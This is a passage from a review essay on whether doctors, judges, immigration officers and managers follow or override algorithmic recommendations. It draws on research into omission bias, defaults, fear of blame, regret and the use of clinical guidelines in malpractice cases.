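The law and ordinary judgment both give this argument some support. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) explain in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* that criminal law tends to punish harmful omissions only in narrow circumstances, often where the person had a particular relationship to the victim. They also describe evidence that people select causes in a similar way. If some plants die because nobody watered them, people see someone who had promised to water them as more of a cause than someone who had made no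 promise. A doctor who is supposed to review every order and lets a dangerous one through is in the same position as the person who promised.

Handfield and colleagues ran experiments in which 580 people played a game for real money. Some players could take money from a victim, and others could pay to undo the loss. Players preferred to punish those who took the money over those who failed to restore it, but a substantial share punished both. They were most likely to do so if they thought punishing both was equally fair.

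*Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) tested the effect of roles more directly, in three experiments that varied whether the people in a story were friends or strangers and whether one had authority over the other. Participants judged harmful acts, such as lying, to be worse than equivalent omissions, such as withholding the truth. The difference was smaller when the person's role carried more responsibility, apparently because participants then paid more attention to the outcome. The pooled evidence on this point is less settled, since in an early version of the meta-analysis, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, one statistical model showed a stronger omission effect where nobody had a clear responsibility and another showed no difference.

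These findings suggest that a professional duty weakens omission bias, but it may not remove it. When Spranca and colleagues asked people to imagine treating the infection, the preference for doing nothing was not reliably smaller in the role of physician than in the role of patient. But the participants were not doctors and may not have felt the duty as a doctor would.

How people see what happened can also differ from what a duty requires. A doctor may know that she is answerable for an order and still feel that she only let the process run. One of Spranca and colleagues' participants said of John's silence, "he just lets it grow". An algorithm that has already proposed a treatment could seem like such a process, even if the doctor has to click to start it. In *Don't blame me*, overseers felt less responsible when the system had grayed out every action but one, which suggests that people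 can select an action without feeling that they chose it.

How others describe a choice can matter too. In *The Making of Homo Honoratus*, Metcalfe, Vlaev and colleagues (2015) studied nearly 40,000 cases of people who owed money to the British government. Repayment roughly doubled when the researchers described the same failure to pay as an action rather than an omission. A doctor might likewise feel more responsible for clicking "I prescribe this drug" than for clicking "Accept".

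The idea that a doctor is letting the process run is most convincing when she supervises hundreds of automated orders. If she fails to stop a bad one, people may suppose she never noticed it. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* (2017) points out that people may judge passive choices leniently because such choices can result from lack of awareness, and so reveal less about intentions. That excuse is much weaker for a doctor who has examined a single patient, read the recommendation and signed the order.

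Omission bias can therefore explain extra blame for overriding mainly where a system acts unless someone vetoes it. Where a professional must confirm or enter each decision, it can contribute only if people see accepting advice as more passive than rejecting it, and the evidence for that is indirect. An experiment could test this by keeping the advice, the decision and the harm the same and varying only whether the system needed the doctor's approval. If omission bias contributes, the extra blame for overriding should be larger when the system would have acted without her approval.

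## How recommendations work as defaults

A default is the option that takes effect, or that people treat as the starting point, unless someone chooses otherwise. The tool's recommendation does not admit the man with chest pain by itself, but it may make admission the doctor's default, so that she feels she needs a reason to send him home but not to keep him. This may be why admitting him might feel safer once the tool has recommended it. Omission bias cannot easily explain that feeling, since she has to give an order either way.

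Defaults can change choices a great deal. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, comparing people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. Making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The effect varied widely. It was clearly positive in 46 datasets, unclear in ten and negative in two.

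### Effort, endorsement and loss

Keeping a default saves effort, because switching takes at least a click and some thought. People may also read a default as advice from whoever set it. A default can also be the reference point from which people count gains and losses, and losses usually weigh more heavily. If the chest-pain doctor starts from admission, discharging the patient gains a free bed but loses protection against a missed heart attack. If she starts from discharge, admitting the patient gains that protection but loses the patient's night at home.

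Jachimowicz and colleagues compared these explanations by having two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each one. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like an endorsement or the status quo, but not when switching took more effort. The researchers warn against concluding that effort is unimportant, since the ratings were rough and few of the studies made switching difficult. Outside these studies, institutions sometimes make switching difficult. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then began requiring a notarized statement.

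Hospital software offers more direct evidence. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine changes to default orders, all of which altered what doctors ordered. When one hospital preselected a platelet count after platelet transfusions, the share of transfusions with such an order rose from 7% to 59.4%, then fell to 7.5% when the hospital undid the change. Another hospital removed heart monitoring from a set of default orders, and the share of patients with an order for it fell from 79.1% to 21.3%. Most of the studies in the review had weak designs, but the reversal in the platelet study makes a coincidence unlikely.

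Doctors may not notice that a default has influenced them. A Michigan hospital cut the default opioid prescription after tonsil surgery from 30 doses to 12 without telling its surgeons. The share of prescriptions for 12 doses rose by 45.3 percentage points relative to a control group. *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2023) reports later interviews with 16 of the surgeons, none of whom had noticed the change. Several who had prescribed 12 doses wrongly believed that the new default had not affected them.

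One surgeon said they were "very hardwired to believe Epic", the hospital's records software, which fits the endorsement explanation. Another said that between operations, "We're not gonna override things", which fits the effort explanation. Neither surgeon mentioned blame, and a surgeon who doesn't know that the default has changed can hardly be worrying about the consequences of rejecting the new one. Doctors may therefore often accept preselected recommendations without any compliance bias.

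Time pressure probably matters too. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments in which defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. A doctor who has examined one patient carefully may be less susceptible to a default than a surgeon clearing paperwork between operations.

### How software makes overriding harder

Professional software can create a default by filling in the recommended choice or by making every other choice harder to make. *Implementing nudges to promote utilization of low tidal volume ventilation (INPUT)*, a trial protocol, includes both methods. One version of the software fills in a low volume of air for each ventilator breath, and the doctor can change it with one click. Another leaves the volume blank but blocks any order above a set limit until the doctor gives a reason.

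Requiring a reason takes a doctor's time and also puts social pressure on her. In the trial described in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, doctors who prescribed an antibiotic against the guidelines had to explain why in the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If they left the box empty, the record would state, "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, which describes a related trial, expected the prompt itself to signal that doctors ought not to prescribe. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* describes a trial that required reasons for opioid prescriptions, and bases the method on research suggesting that people follow norms out of concern for their reputation. Requiring a reason is closer to compliance bias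 than preselecting a box is, because the doctor has to defend her decision to colleagues.

Paperwork may discourage poorly founded decisions as well as good ones. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) cites a study of New York police officers who had to start documenting street stops more fully. They made fewer stops, and their searches turned up contraband more often, which suggests that many of the stops they gave up had been poorly founded.

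Giving a reason for an override may take almost no effort if nobody reads it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them. They typed their own explanations for 13,461 alerts, and 68% of those explanations were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

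Hospitals can also let an algorithm decide which patients get a default order. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 562 patients whom an algorithm had identified as having advanced cancer. In one group, the software ordered a palliative care consultation by default, and doctors who opted out had to give a reason. In that group, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% of those receiving usual care. The trial tested the default order and the required reason together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

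In *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a current trial, software prompts doctors to justify certain opioid prescriptions when an algorithm predicts that the patient has a raised risk of overdose.

At other institutions, a supervisor can reverse an override before it takes effect. Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) see a risk tool's recommendation before deciding whether to detain or release an immigrant, but a supervisor can overrule their decision. An officer who departs from the tool may therefore have to justify doing so even if nothing goes wrong afterwards.

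### Kentucky's bail recommendations

To find out whether a recommendation has an effect beyond the information in it, researchers need a place that introduced the prediction first and the recommendation later, as Kentucky did. Kentucky judges set bail in phone calls of a few minutes, during which a court officer described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could also say whether the state's tool rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. Judges did not hear the score behind the rating.

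The law took effect in June 2011 and recommended release without money bail for defendants who scored below 14, the cut-off between moderate and high risk. It made no recommendation for defendants rated high risk, and it left the ratings unchanged. Albright analyzed more than 130,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring formula stayed the same. The analysis excludes offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, since those cases might have changed the mix of defendants.

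Albright first used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about 50% from the starting rate of 31%. The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13. High-risk defendants did not benefit, as they should have if judges had become more lenient for some general reason, such as crowded jails. Even so, judges overrode the new recommendation in roughly half of the cases where it applied.

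The second method compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Someone who scored 13 posed almost the same predicted risk as someone who scored 14, but after June 2011 the recommendation applied only to the first. The first was also rated moderate risk and the second high risk, and defendants just above the cut-off more often had a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in bail decisions from the later one, a method called difference-in-discontinuities.

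| Cut-off | Extra release without money bail just below it, before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (recommendation stops here after June 2011) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Before this, 16% of defendants scoring 14 had been released without money bail, so the rise of 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%. But it could overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the ratings, which had been optional. Some judges may have been responding to a rating they used to ignore.

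Albright estimated how often judges used the ratings before the law by comparing cases on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk. The recommendation was the same on both sides, so any gap in judges' decisions there came from the rating. The gap before the law was 80% as large as the gap afterwards (7.9 ÷ 9.9), which suggests that judges were already using the ratings in about 80% of cases.

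Let *R* be the effect of the recommendation and *L* the effect of a moderate rating instead of a high one, both in percentage points. If 20% of cases involved judges newly using the ratings, the change at the upper cut-off was 6.2 = *R* + 0.2 × *L*. Even if the ratings caused all of the 6.5-point gap before the law, *L* is at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1. The recommendation therefore accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% for these marginal cases.

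This range depends heavily on the 80% estimate, which comes from less than three months of data before the law. If judges had been using the ratings in only half of cases, the lower end would be about zero.

A simpler test supports the larger estimates. Albright looked at defendants arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. Before the law, 66% were released without money bail, and the rate then rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants. Judges would learn almost nothing new about these defendants from a "low risk" rating, so the increase is unlikely to have happened because judges began consulting the ratings.

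### Information or the cost of a mistake

Kentucky's judges already had the risk ratings, so the recommendations should have had little effect if they worked only by telling judges about risk. Albright suggests that the recommendation instead made one kind of mistake less damaging to the judge. Suppose a defendant has a chance *p* of committing a crime or missing court if released, and the resulting criticism would place a burden *m* on the judge. Money bail has a chance *q* of keeping the defendant in jail, which would place a burden *d* on the judge. The judge sets money bail when *p* × *m* is greater than *q* × *d*.

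For example, if *q* is 50% and *m* is ten times *d*, the judge sets money bail whenever the risk of misconduct is above 5%. If a recommendation to release halves *m*, because the judge can now point to the legislature, the threshold rises to 10%. A defendant with a 7% risk would then be released without money bail, even though the estimated risk had not changed. Albright told McKay (*Who decides?*, 2025) that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Some New York judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

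On this account, Kentucky's judges gained protection by following the recommendation. The study is weaker evidence that they feared blame for overriding it, because overriding it meant setting money bail, and an unnecessary detention seldom comes to light. Albright relies on anecdotes for the opposite case, releasing a defendant against the recommendation. In one, a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

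The Kentucky results also have explanations that do not involve blame. Judges may have taken the law as an endorsement and accepted the legislature's view of how much risk was tolerable. The ratings gave no probabilities, so judges may have inferred that a "moderate" risk was lower than they had supposed, but this would not explain the change for defendants who were obviously low-risk. Giving a reason for an override also added a step to a short call. And judges may have followed the recommendation because it was in a statute, regardless of who would be blamed. Court records do not show what the judges were thinking, so Albright cannot separate these motives.

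Studies of other courts have generally found smaller effects. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the effect of such tools on bail and sentencing decisions as "modest or nonexistent". The Kentucky study is compatible with this because it measured the effect of adding a recommendation to ratings that judges already had. The state's legislature also backed the recommendation. In one laboratory study described in *Man and machine*, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, but they did not have to defend a release to voters.

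### Judges before an election

If judges follow recommendations because they fear blame, they should follow them more when blame would hurt them more. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this by comparing bail judges who were up for re-election with judges who were not. Just before the election, the judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. An approaching election does not make an algorithm's advice more accurate, so the judges were probably responding to the consequences for themselves.

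The comparison covers 38,953 cases but only 55 judges, 17 of them up for re-election. It also does not establish that the judges worried about overriding the algorithm in particular. Detention is also the cautious option, like admission in the chest-pain case, and an election could make judges wary of releasing anyone who looked dangerous, even if no tool had advised against it.

Following the algorithm more did not noticeably improve results either, since rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed. That is somewhat surprising, because *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by the same researchers, found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

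### Immigration officers and their supervisors

ICE's risk tool could originally recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. On June 5, 2017, the agency removed the option to recommend release. Hausman compared decisions just before and just after that date, so gradual changes in policy or in the people arrested are unlikely to explain a sudden difference. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

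This looks like the Kentucky result in reverse, but ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time and made it refer about two thirds fewer cases to supervisors. Hausman cannot tell how much of the fall came from the missing recommendation and how much from the new scores, so the study is much weaker evidence than Albright's that recommendations matter apart from predictions.

People's willingness to override a recommendation to detain varies by setting. Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. The judges in the election study did the opposite. According to figures from Angelova and colleagues, they released 67% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained only 12% of those it recommended releasing.

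Hausman suggests that ICE officers may have followed detention recommendations so closely because they lack a judge's independence. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases, yet officers overrode it only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. A judge who releases someone against an algorithm's advice may face criticism if that person commits a crime, but a supervisor could reverse an ICE officer's decision even if the person had done nothing wrong.

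## Regret and felt responsibility after overriding and after following

Professionals face outside pressure from elections, supervisors and demands for written reasons. A doctor may also hesitate to override a tool because she expects to feel worse about a bad outcome than if she had followed the tool, even if nobody else finds out. Whether this anticipated regret favors following the tool depends on what she will learn about the option she rejected and whether she can see her decision as reasonable.

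### Regret theory

Standard economic theory assumes that people value a decision by what they end up with. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bell (1982) proposed that they also care about what they would have had if they had chosen differently, and may give up some money to avoid regret. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed a similar theory independently in the same year. A simple version is:

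*U* = *v*(*x*) − *r*(*v*(*y*) − *v*(*x*))

Here *v*(*x*) is the value of the outcome a person got and *v*(*y*) is the value of the outcome the other option would have brought. The regret term *r* is zero if the other option would have been no better, and otherwise grows with the gap between the two values.

A doctor who regards a missed heart attack as 19 times as bad as a needless admission will admit any patient whose risk is above 5%. If regret makes every mistake she finds out about twice as bad, and she finds out about both kinds, her threshold stays at 5%. But an emergency doctor may never hear how an admitted patient's stay went. If she finds out only about missed heart attacks, they become 38 times as bad as a needless admission, and her threshold falls to about 2.6% (1 ÷ 39). Regret can also lower her threshold if it grows faster than the gap between the actual outcome and what the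 other choice would have led to, because a disaster then causes disproportionately more regret than a small mistake.

This calculation does not include the tool's recommendation. In the earlier example, two doctors each discharge a patient, one against a tool's advice and one in line with it. If both patients have equally severe heart attacks, the doctors have the same outcome and have given up the same alternative, so the formula gives them equal regret. The recommendation can affect regret only if it changes what a doctor knows about the alternative, or if regret depends on more than comparing outcomes.

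### Learning what the other option would have brought

Bell argued in a later paper that regret may depend on whether people find out how the rejected option would have turned out. *The impact of doubt on the experience of regret* (van de Calseyde, Zeelenberg and Evers, 2018) cites seven studies in which people expected or felt the most regret when they learned the outcomes of both options.

Bail judges can learn that a release was a mistake but not that a detention was, so anticipated regret should incline them to follow advice to detain and override advice to release. But regret cannot be the main influence on every judge, since those in the election study released most of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining.

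When the chest-pain doctor sends the man home against the tool's advice, his chart records the alternative she rejected. If norm theory is right, this should increase her regret. If she had discharged him on the tool's advice, the heart attack would show just as clearly that she should have admitted him, but the chart might have no record of anyone suggesting admission.

If a doctor rejects an algorithm's advice to prescribe a blood thinner and the patient has a stroke, she doesn't know whether the drug would have prevented it. That uncertainty may not comfort her. *New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) describes work by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede, who found that people may feel less regret when they can observe the option they rejected than when it remains unknown, possibly because they imagine the unknown option as better than it was.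 If so, the doctor might feel some relief on learning that the drug would not have helped.

A doctor who follows the tool may also have a recorded alternative, such as an assessment she wrote before opening it or a colleague's note of disagreement. Her own first judgment may be especially painful to recall. Van de Calseyde and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Kirkebøen and colleagues in which people who switched from the right option to the wrong one felt more regret than people who had chosen the wrong one from the start. A doctor who intended to admit the man, and discharged him only because the tool recommended it, has made this kind of switch. She could easily regret following the tool more than another doctor regrets overriding it.

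### Regret and self-blame

*Regret in Decision Making* (Connolly and Zeelenberg, 2002) sets out decision justification theory, which divides regret into two parts. One comes from comparing the outcome with what might have been, and the other is self-blame for choosing badly. A doctor who examined her patient carefully before sending him home may wish very much that she had admitted him and still think her decision was sound. If she skipped the examination, she also blames herself for the decision.

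On this theory, the recommendation matters because it can change how well the doctor can justify her choice, even though it does not change the comparison between a heart attack at home and one in hospital. Advice to discharge gives her a reason for having sent the man home. If the tool advised admission, she needs a stronger reason of her own, such as the pain when she pressed his ribs. The theory also allows that following the tool can sometimes bring more self-blame than overriding it, since she may find it harder to excuse accepting advice from a tool she knew was unreliable than overriding it after a careful examination.

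Van de Calseyde and colleagues found that people who began to doubt a decision after making it felt more regret when it went wrong, because they blamed themselves more. Doubt before the decision had no clear effect. The experiments and pilot studies, which had 2,268 participants in total, tested the theory against the rival view that bad news hurts more when it comes as a surprise. The finding contradicts that view, which predicts that people who already doubt a decision will regret it less when it fails.

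The timing of a software warning could matter. If a tool shows a conflicting recommendation after a doctor has signed a discharge, she may be left wondering whether she was wrong. A warning she considered and rejected before signing may not have the same effect, unless it still bothers her afterward. The experiments did not involve algorithms, so this is a guess.

People who anticipate self-blame may also choose differently. *The Moderating Role of Regret Aversion in Reason-Based Choice* reports experiments in which making regret more prominent eliminated the influence of considerations that other people had judged unreasonable, but strengthened the influence of one they had judged acceptable. Expected self-blame and expected justifiability predicted people's preferences. A doctor worried about regret would therefore probably lean towards the tool if she considers it a good reason for her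 decision, and away from it if she does not.

The way researchers ask about feelings can affect the answer. In *Regret and Responsibility in the Evaluation of Decision Outcomes*, Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan reported five experiments in which imaginary people had identical gains or losses, some through their own choices and others not. The results challenged the idea that a loss feels worse when it follows from a person's own choice. Researchers who later repeated the design also found no difference in happiness, but when they asked directly about regret, they found more of it after people had chosen for themselves. People seemed more disappointed when a computer had assigned them the bad outcome.

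Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues explain in *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* that people feel regret when a decision looks wrong in retrospect and disappointment when an outcome falls short of expectations. A doctor who follows a tool might therefore feel less regret but more disappointment, and be no happier overall.

### A direct comparison in consumer choices

In *AI Advisor or Human Expert*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska (2026) compared regret after following advice with regret after rejecting it. They recruited 366 people online and kept 212 after excluding those who did not finish, took too little or too much time, or failed a check. Each participant imagined buying plane tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in the stock market. The adviser was an AI algorithm for some participants and a human expert for others. Some imagined that they had followed the advice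 in all three stories, and the rest imagined that they had rejected it each time.

Every story ends badly. In the one about plane tickets, the adviser recommends waiting. Travelers who follow this advice see the price rise from 542 to 778 Polish złoty. Those who reject it pay 778 and then see the price fall to 542. Either way, they could have saved 236 złoty by doing the opposite.

The table gives average regret on a scale from 1 to 5.

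| | Followed advice that proved wrong | Rejected advice that proved right |
|---|---|---|
| Plane tickets | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Winter jacket | 3.94 | 3.69 |
| Stock market | 4.02 | 4.33 |
| Algorithm's advice, all stories | 4.10 | 3.93 |
| Expert's advice, all stories | 3.96 | 4.07 |

Overall, regret did not differ significantly between people who had followed the advice and people who had rejected it (F = 0.14, p = .707). The effect of rejecting advice differed slightly between the algorithm and the expert (p = .049). But neither followers nor rejecters showed a clear difference in regret between the two advisers, so the slight difference may be due to chance.

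When the advice came from an algorithm, people who rejected it reported slightly less regret than those who followed it, the opposite of what we would expect if overriding were more painful. Based on the reported standard errors, the true difference could plausibly range from 0.38 points less regret after rejecting the advice to 0.04 points more. Taken at face value, this range suggests that overriding adds little regret, if any.

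The stock market story was the only one in which people who rejected the advice felt more regret than those who followed it. It involved a 35% loss, a missed gain of 25% and a failure to save enough for a mortgage deposit. Under regret theory, the large gap between what people got and what they could have had would explain this. Stachowicz and Idzikowska think the missed gain may have been especially noticeable, but they warn that the stories differed in too many ways to identify the cause.

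Their measure of regret was also weak. It averaged agreement with two statements, one about wishing the choice had been different and one about feeling responsible for what happened. Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing and usually lies between 0 and 1, was only 0.26 to 0.51 for the study's measures of regret and disappointment. One reason may be that people can wish they had chosen differently without blaming themselves, as decision justification theory holds. If overriding raised felt responsibility while following raised the wish to have chosen differently, the average would hide both effects.

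Stachowicz and Idzikowska acknowledge another problem. Everyone who followed the advice got bad advice, and everyone who rejected it turned down good advice, so people who followed may have regretted trusting a poor adviser. They were much less willing to use the same adviser again, at 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.75 among those who had rejected good advice.

In the story about plane tickets, the action differed as well, because people who followed the advice waited while those who rejected it bought immediately. A fairer test would compare a traveler who followed the tool's advice with one who rejected it, where both bought immediately and the price then fell.

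The purchases were imaginary, like the consulting job in Kornowicz and colleagues' experiment, and nobody else could be harmed. The study is therefore evidence against a strong general tendency to regret overriding an algorithm more than following it, but we can infer little from it about a doctor whose patient has been injured.

### Sharing responsibility with an adviser

*Don't blame me* examined felt responsibility more directly. Its 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone getting into difficulty. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system left some participants all six actions and others only four, two or one, graying out the rest as unsafe. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

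Participants with only one available action felt less responsible and saw less of a connection between their actions and the crash. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. This suggests that people feel responsible as long as they have some real choice. If so, a recommendation may do little to reduce how responsible a doctor feels when she is free to reject it.

However, the experiment did not compare following with overriding. The AI restricted people's choices without recommending one of the remaining actions, except in the group where it left only one. Participants in that group rejected the action in just 22 of 700 decisions, and rejecting it would not have solved the drone's problem. A doctor who can admit or discharge her patient has a much more meaningful alternative.

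A person might also feel less responsible because an adviser seems to share the responsibility. *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023) asked 806 people to consider medical and financial decisions, rate how responsible human and algorithmic advisers were, and choose between them. Participants saw human advisers as more responsible, which made them more likely to choose a human. When the researchers made it harder to pass responsibility to an adviser, people rated human advisers as less responsible but hardly changed their ratings of algorithms. They may already have thought that an algorithm could not take much responsibility.

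By that reasoning, following an algorithm should relieve a doctor of less responsibility than following a colleague. But participants chose an adviser before anything had gone wrong, so their answers show what they expected an adviser to be answerable for. They don't show how responsible people would feel after following or overriding one.

In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested the sharing of responsibility in a study of 143 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, all of whom supervised staff and controlled budgets. The managers saw five years of sales figures for medical walking aids and a forecast for the next year from either a marketing expert or an AI. They could accept the forecast or adjust it. The researchers had deliberately used a poor forecasting method, so the managers had good reason to adjust it.

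Managers whose final forecast was off by more than 10% had to write a justification of at least 200 characters. But the researchers told some managers in advance that they would be exempt if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, which made the asymmetry between overriding and following explicit.

Managers who made larger adjustments felt more responsible for the final forecast, with a correlation of 0.29. They rated their responsibility before they learned the actual sales, so they were not reacting to success or failure. This supports the idea that overriding increases felt responsibility, but the correlation is modest, and managers who already felt more responsible may have made larger adjustments as a result.

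The exemption from writing a justification is better evidence of cause because the researchers decided who received it. Managers with the exemption felt less responsible, whether the adviser was a person or an AI. This is consistent with compliance bias, but excluding managers who misunderstood the instructions left uneven groups of 56 with the exemption and 87 without it. The exemption also made following the advice safer without changing the adviser's information, so its effect cannot be attributed to the recommendation alone.

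Feeling less responsible did not always make managers follow advice more closely. When the adviser was a person, the exemption reduced the average adjustment from 5.05% to 2.76%. When the adviser was an AI, managers with the exemption adjusted slightly more (5.99%) than those without it (5.18%). Among managers with both an AI adviser and the exemption, those who felt comfortable interacting with the AI adjusted less (4.48%) than those who did not (6.85%), but these two groups had only 33 people combined.

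Aschauer and colleagues suggest that the managers doubted whether their superiors would let them blame an AI. A manager could feel less responsible after accepting the AI's forecast and still consider the AI a poor scapegoat. The finding also suggests that protection from blame won't always make professionals follow an algorithm.

### What professionals feel and what they fear

Little direct evidence exists on how professionals feel after following or overriding an algorithm. Aschauer and colleagues studied practising managers, but they measured felt responsibility before the outcome and did not measure regret. The plane-ticket and drone studies tested members of the public. None of these studies compares professionals' regret or self-blame after following or overriding an algorithm in a real case that ended badly. Any prediction of how the chest-pain doctor would feel is therefore based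 mostly on lay people's reactions to imagined or simulated mistakes.

Interviews with physicians show what they fear, but not how they would feel afterwards. One psychiatrist asked Stroud and colleagues, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" In Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, the organizational psychologist Shefali Patil explains that even doctors who follow an AI may have to answer for its mistakes, because the AI is not a person.

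In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) showed ten physicians a mock-up of a medical records system with AI advice. They heard fears about both overriding the advice and following it. One physician worried about how a recorded decision to reject the AI would look in a lawsuit. Another imagined accepting a diagnosis of acid reflux and missing a heart attack, in which case "we're in deep trouble." All ten worried that doctors would rely on the system without thinking.

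Most of these physicians said they would disregard the AI altogether if it disagreed with them, because using it might expose them to additional liability. Ten interviews about an imaginary system cannot establish how common this reaction is, but they suggest that fear of a lawsuit can make a doctor less willing to follow an algorithm, as well as less willing to override it.

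## Clinical guidelines and defensive conformity before algorithms

Doctors faced a similar problem long before hospitals bought prediction software. Medical societies, governments and insurers write clinical practice guidelines, which are consensus statements on how to treat a particular condition. A doctor may depart from a guideline, just as she may override an algorithm, but if her patient is then harmed, a lawyer can ask her in court why she did. Decades of malpractice cases therefore offer some evidence on whether following a recommendation is safer and whether fear of a lawsuit makes doctors follow it.

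### What the law expects of a doctor

A doctor is negligent if her treatment falls below the standard of care. *Of Swords and Shields* (Mello, 2001) explains that most American states define this standard by custom, meaning what doctors in the same specialty do in similar circumstances. Custom carries less weight in other industries. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry could be at fault for being slow to adopt a useful device. Courts rarely apply this reasoning to medicine, so a doctor who does what her colleagues do is fairly safe from being found negligent. Under one much-cited ruling, she need only give the care that "minimally competent physicians" would give with the same facilities.

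Custom does not always protect doctors, however. In *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 case in Washington State, a woman lost much of her sight to glaucoma after her ophthalmologists went years without testing the pressure in her eyes. Ophthalmologists did not usually test patients under 40 because glaucoma was rare at that age. The state's supreme court found the defendants negligent anyway, since the test was cheap and easy and could have prevented the damage. Alarmed doctors and insurers lobbied for a law to overturn the decision.

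### Guidelines as evidence

A written guideline is hearsay, because the people who wrote it are not in court to answer questions. American courts often admit guidelines under an exception for "learned treatises", once an expert witness testifies that the profession regards them as authoritative. The jury can then weigh the guideline against the other evidence, including testimony from experts who disagree with it.

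*The Role of Practice Guidelines in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Mackey and Liang, 2011) describes a case much like the chest-pain example. A cardiologist examined a man with chest pain, ordered an X-ray and two electrocardiograms, one of them on a treadmill, and decided that he did not need to be in hospital. The man died at home three hours later, and his widow sued. The cardiologist won, largely because guidelines from two national heart associations supported his decision, even though it looked riskier than keeping the man in hospital.

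Patients can use guidelines too, to show that a doctor departed from accepted practice. According to Mello, many courts go further and presume that a guideline the patient offers sets the standard of care. The doctor then has to show that the guideline did not fit the case.

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence courts but do not bind them, has now approved a rule that can let a doctor defend a malpractice case with a practice guideline alone, but does not let a patient prove one that way. Hall (2026), in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, illustrates the rule with breast cancer screening. A federal task force recommends a mammogram no more than every two years for women at ordinary risk. Suppose a doctor tells such a patient that she does not need annual mammograms, and 20 months after her last one the patient learns that she has advanced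 cancer. The task force's guideline could be enough for a jury to find in the doctor's favor, even if no expert testified that the advice was acceptable. But if the patient's only evidence was that the American Cancer Society recommends annual screening, her case would fail.

Hall, who helped write the rule, defends it by arguing that the patient has to prove that the doctor met no acceptable standard. Following an authoritative guideline is good evidence that the doctor met one, while a doctor who departs from a guideline may still have met another. Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, two prominent lawyers for patients, have attacked the rule as unfair. If Hall is right, following a guideline has a legal advantage even though the law does not treat departing from one as careless in itself.

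### How often guidelines help or hurt

Hyams and colleagues (1995), in *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation*, examined how each side used guidelines in 259 claims at two American malpractice insurers. Guidelines played a part in only 17 claims. They counted against the doctor in 12 and in the doctor's favor in four, and one was unclear. The researchers also surveyed 578 malpractice attorneys, who reported that guidelines implicated the doctor in 54% of cases and cleared the doctor in 22.7%.

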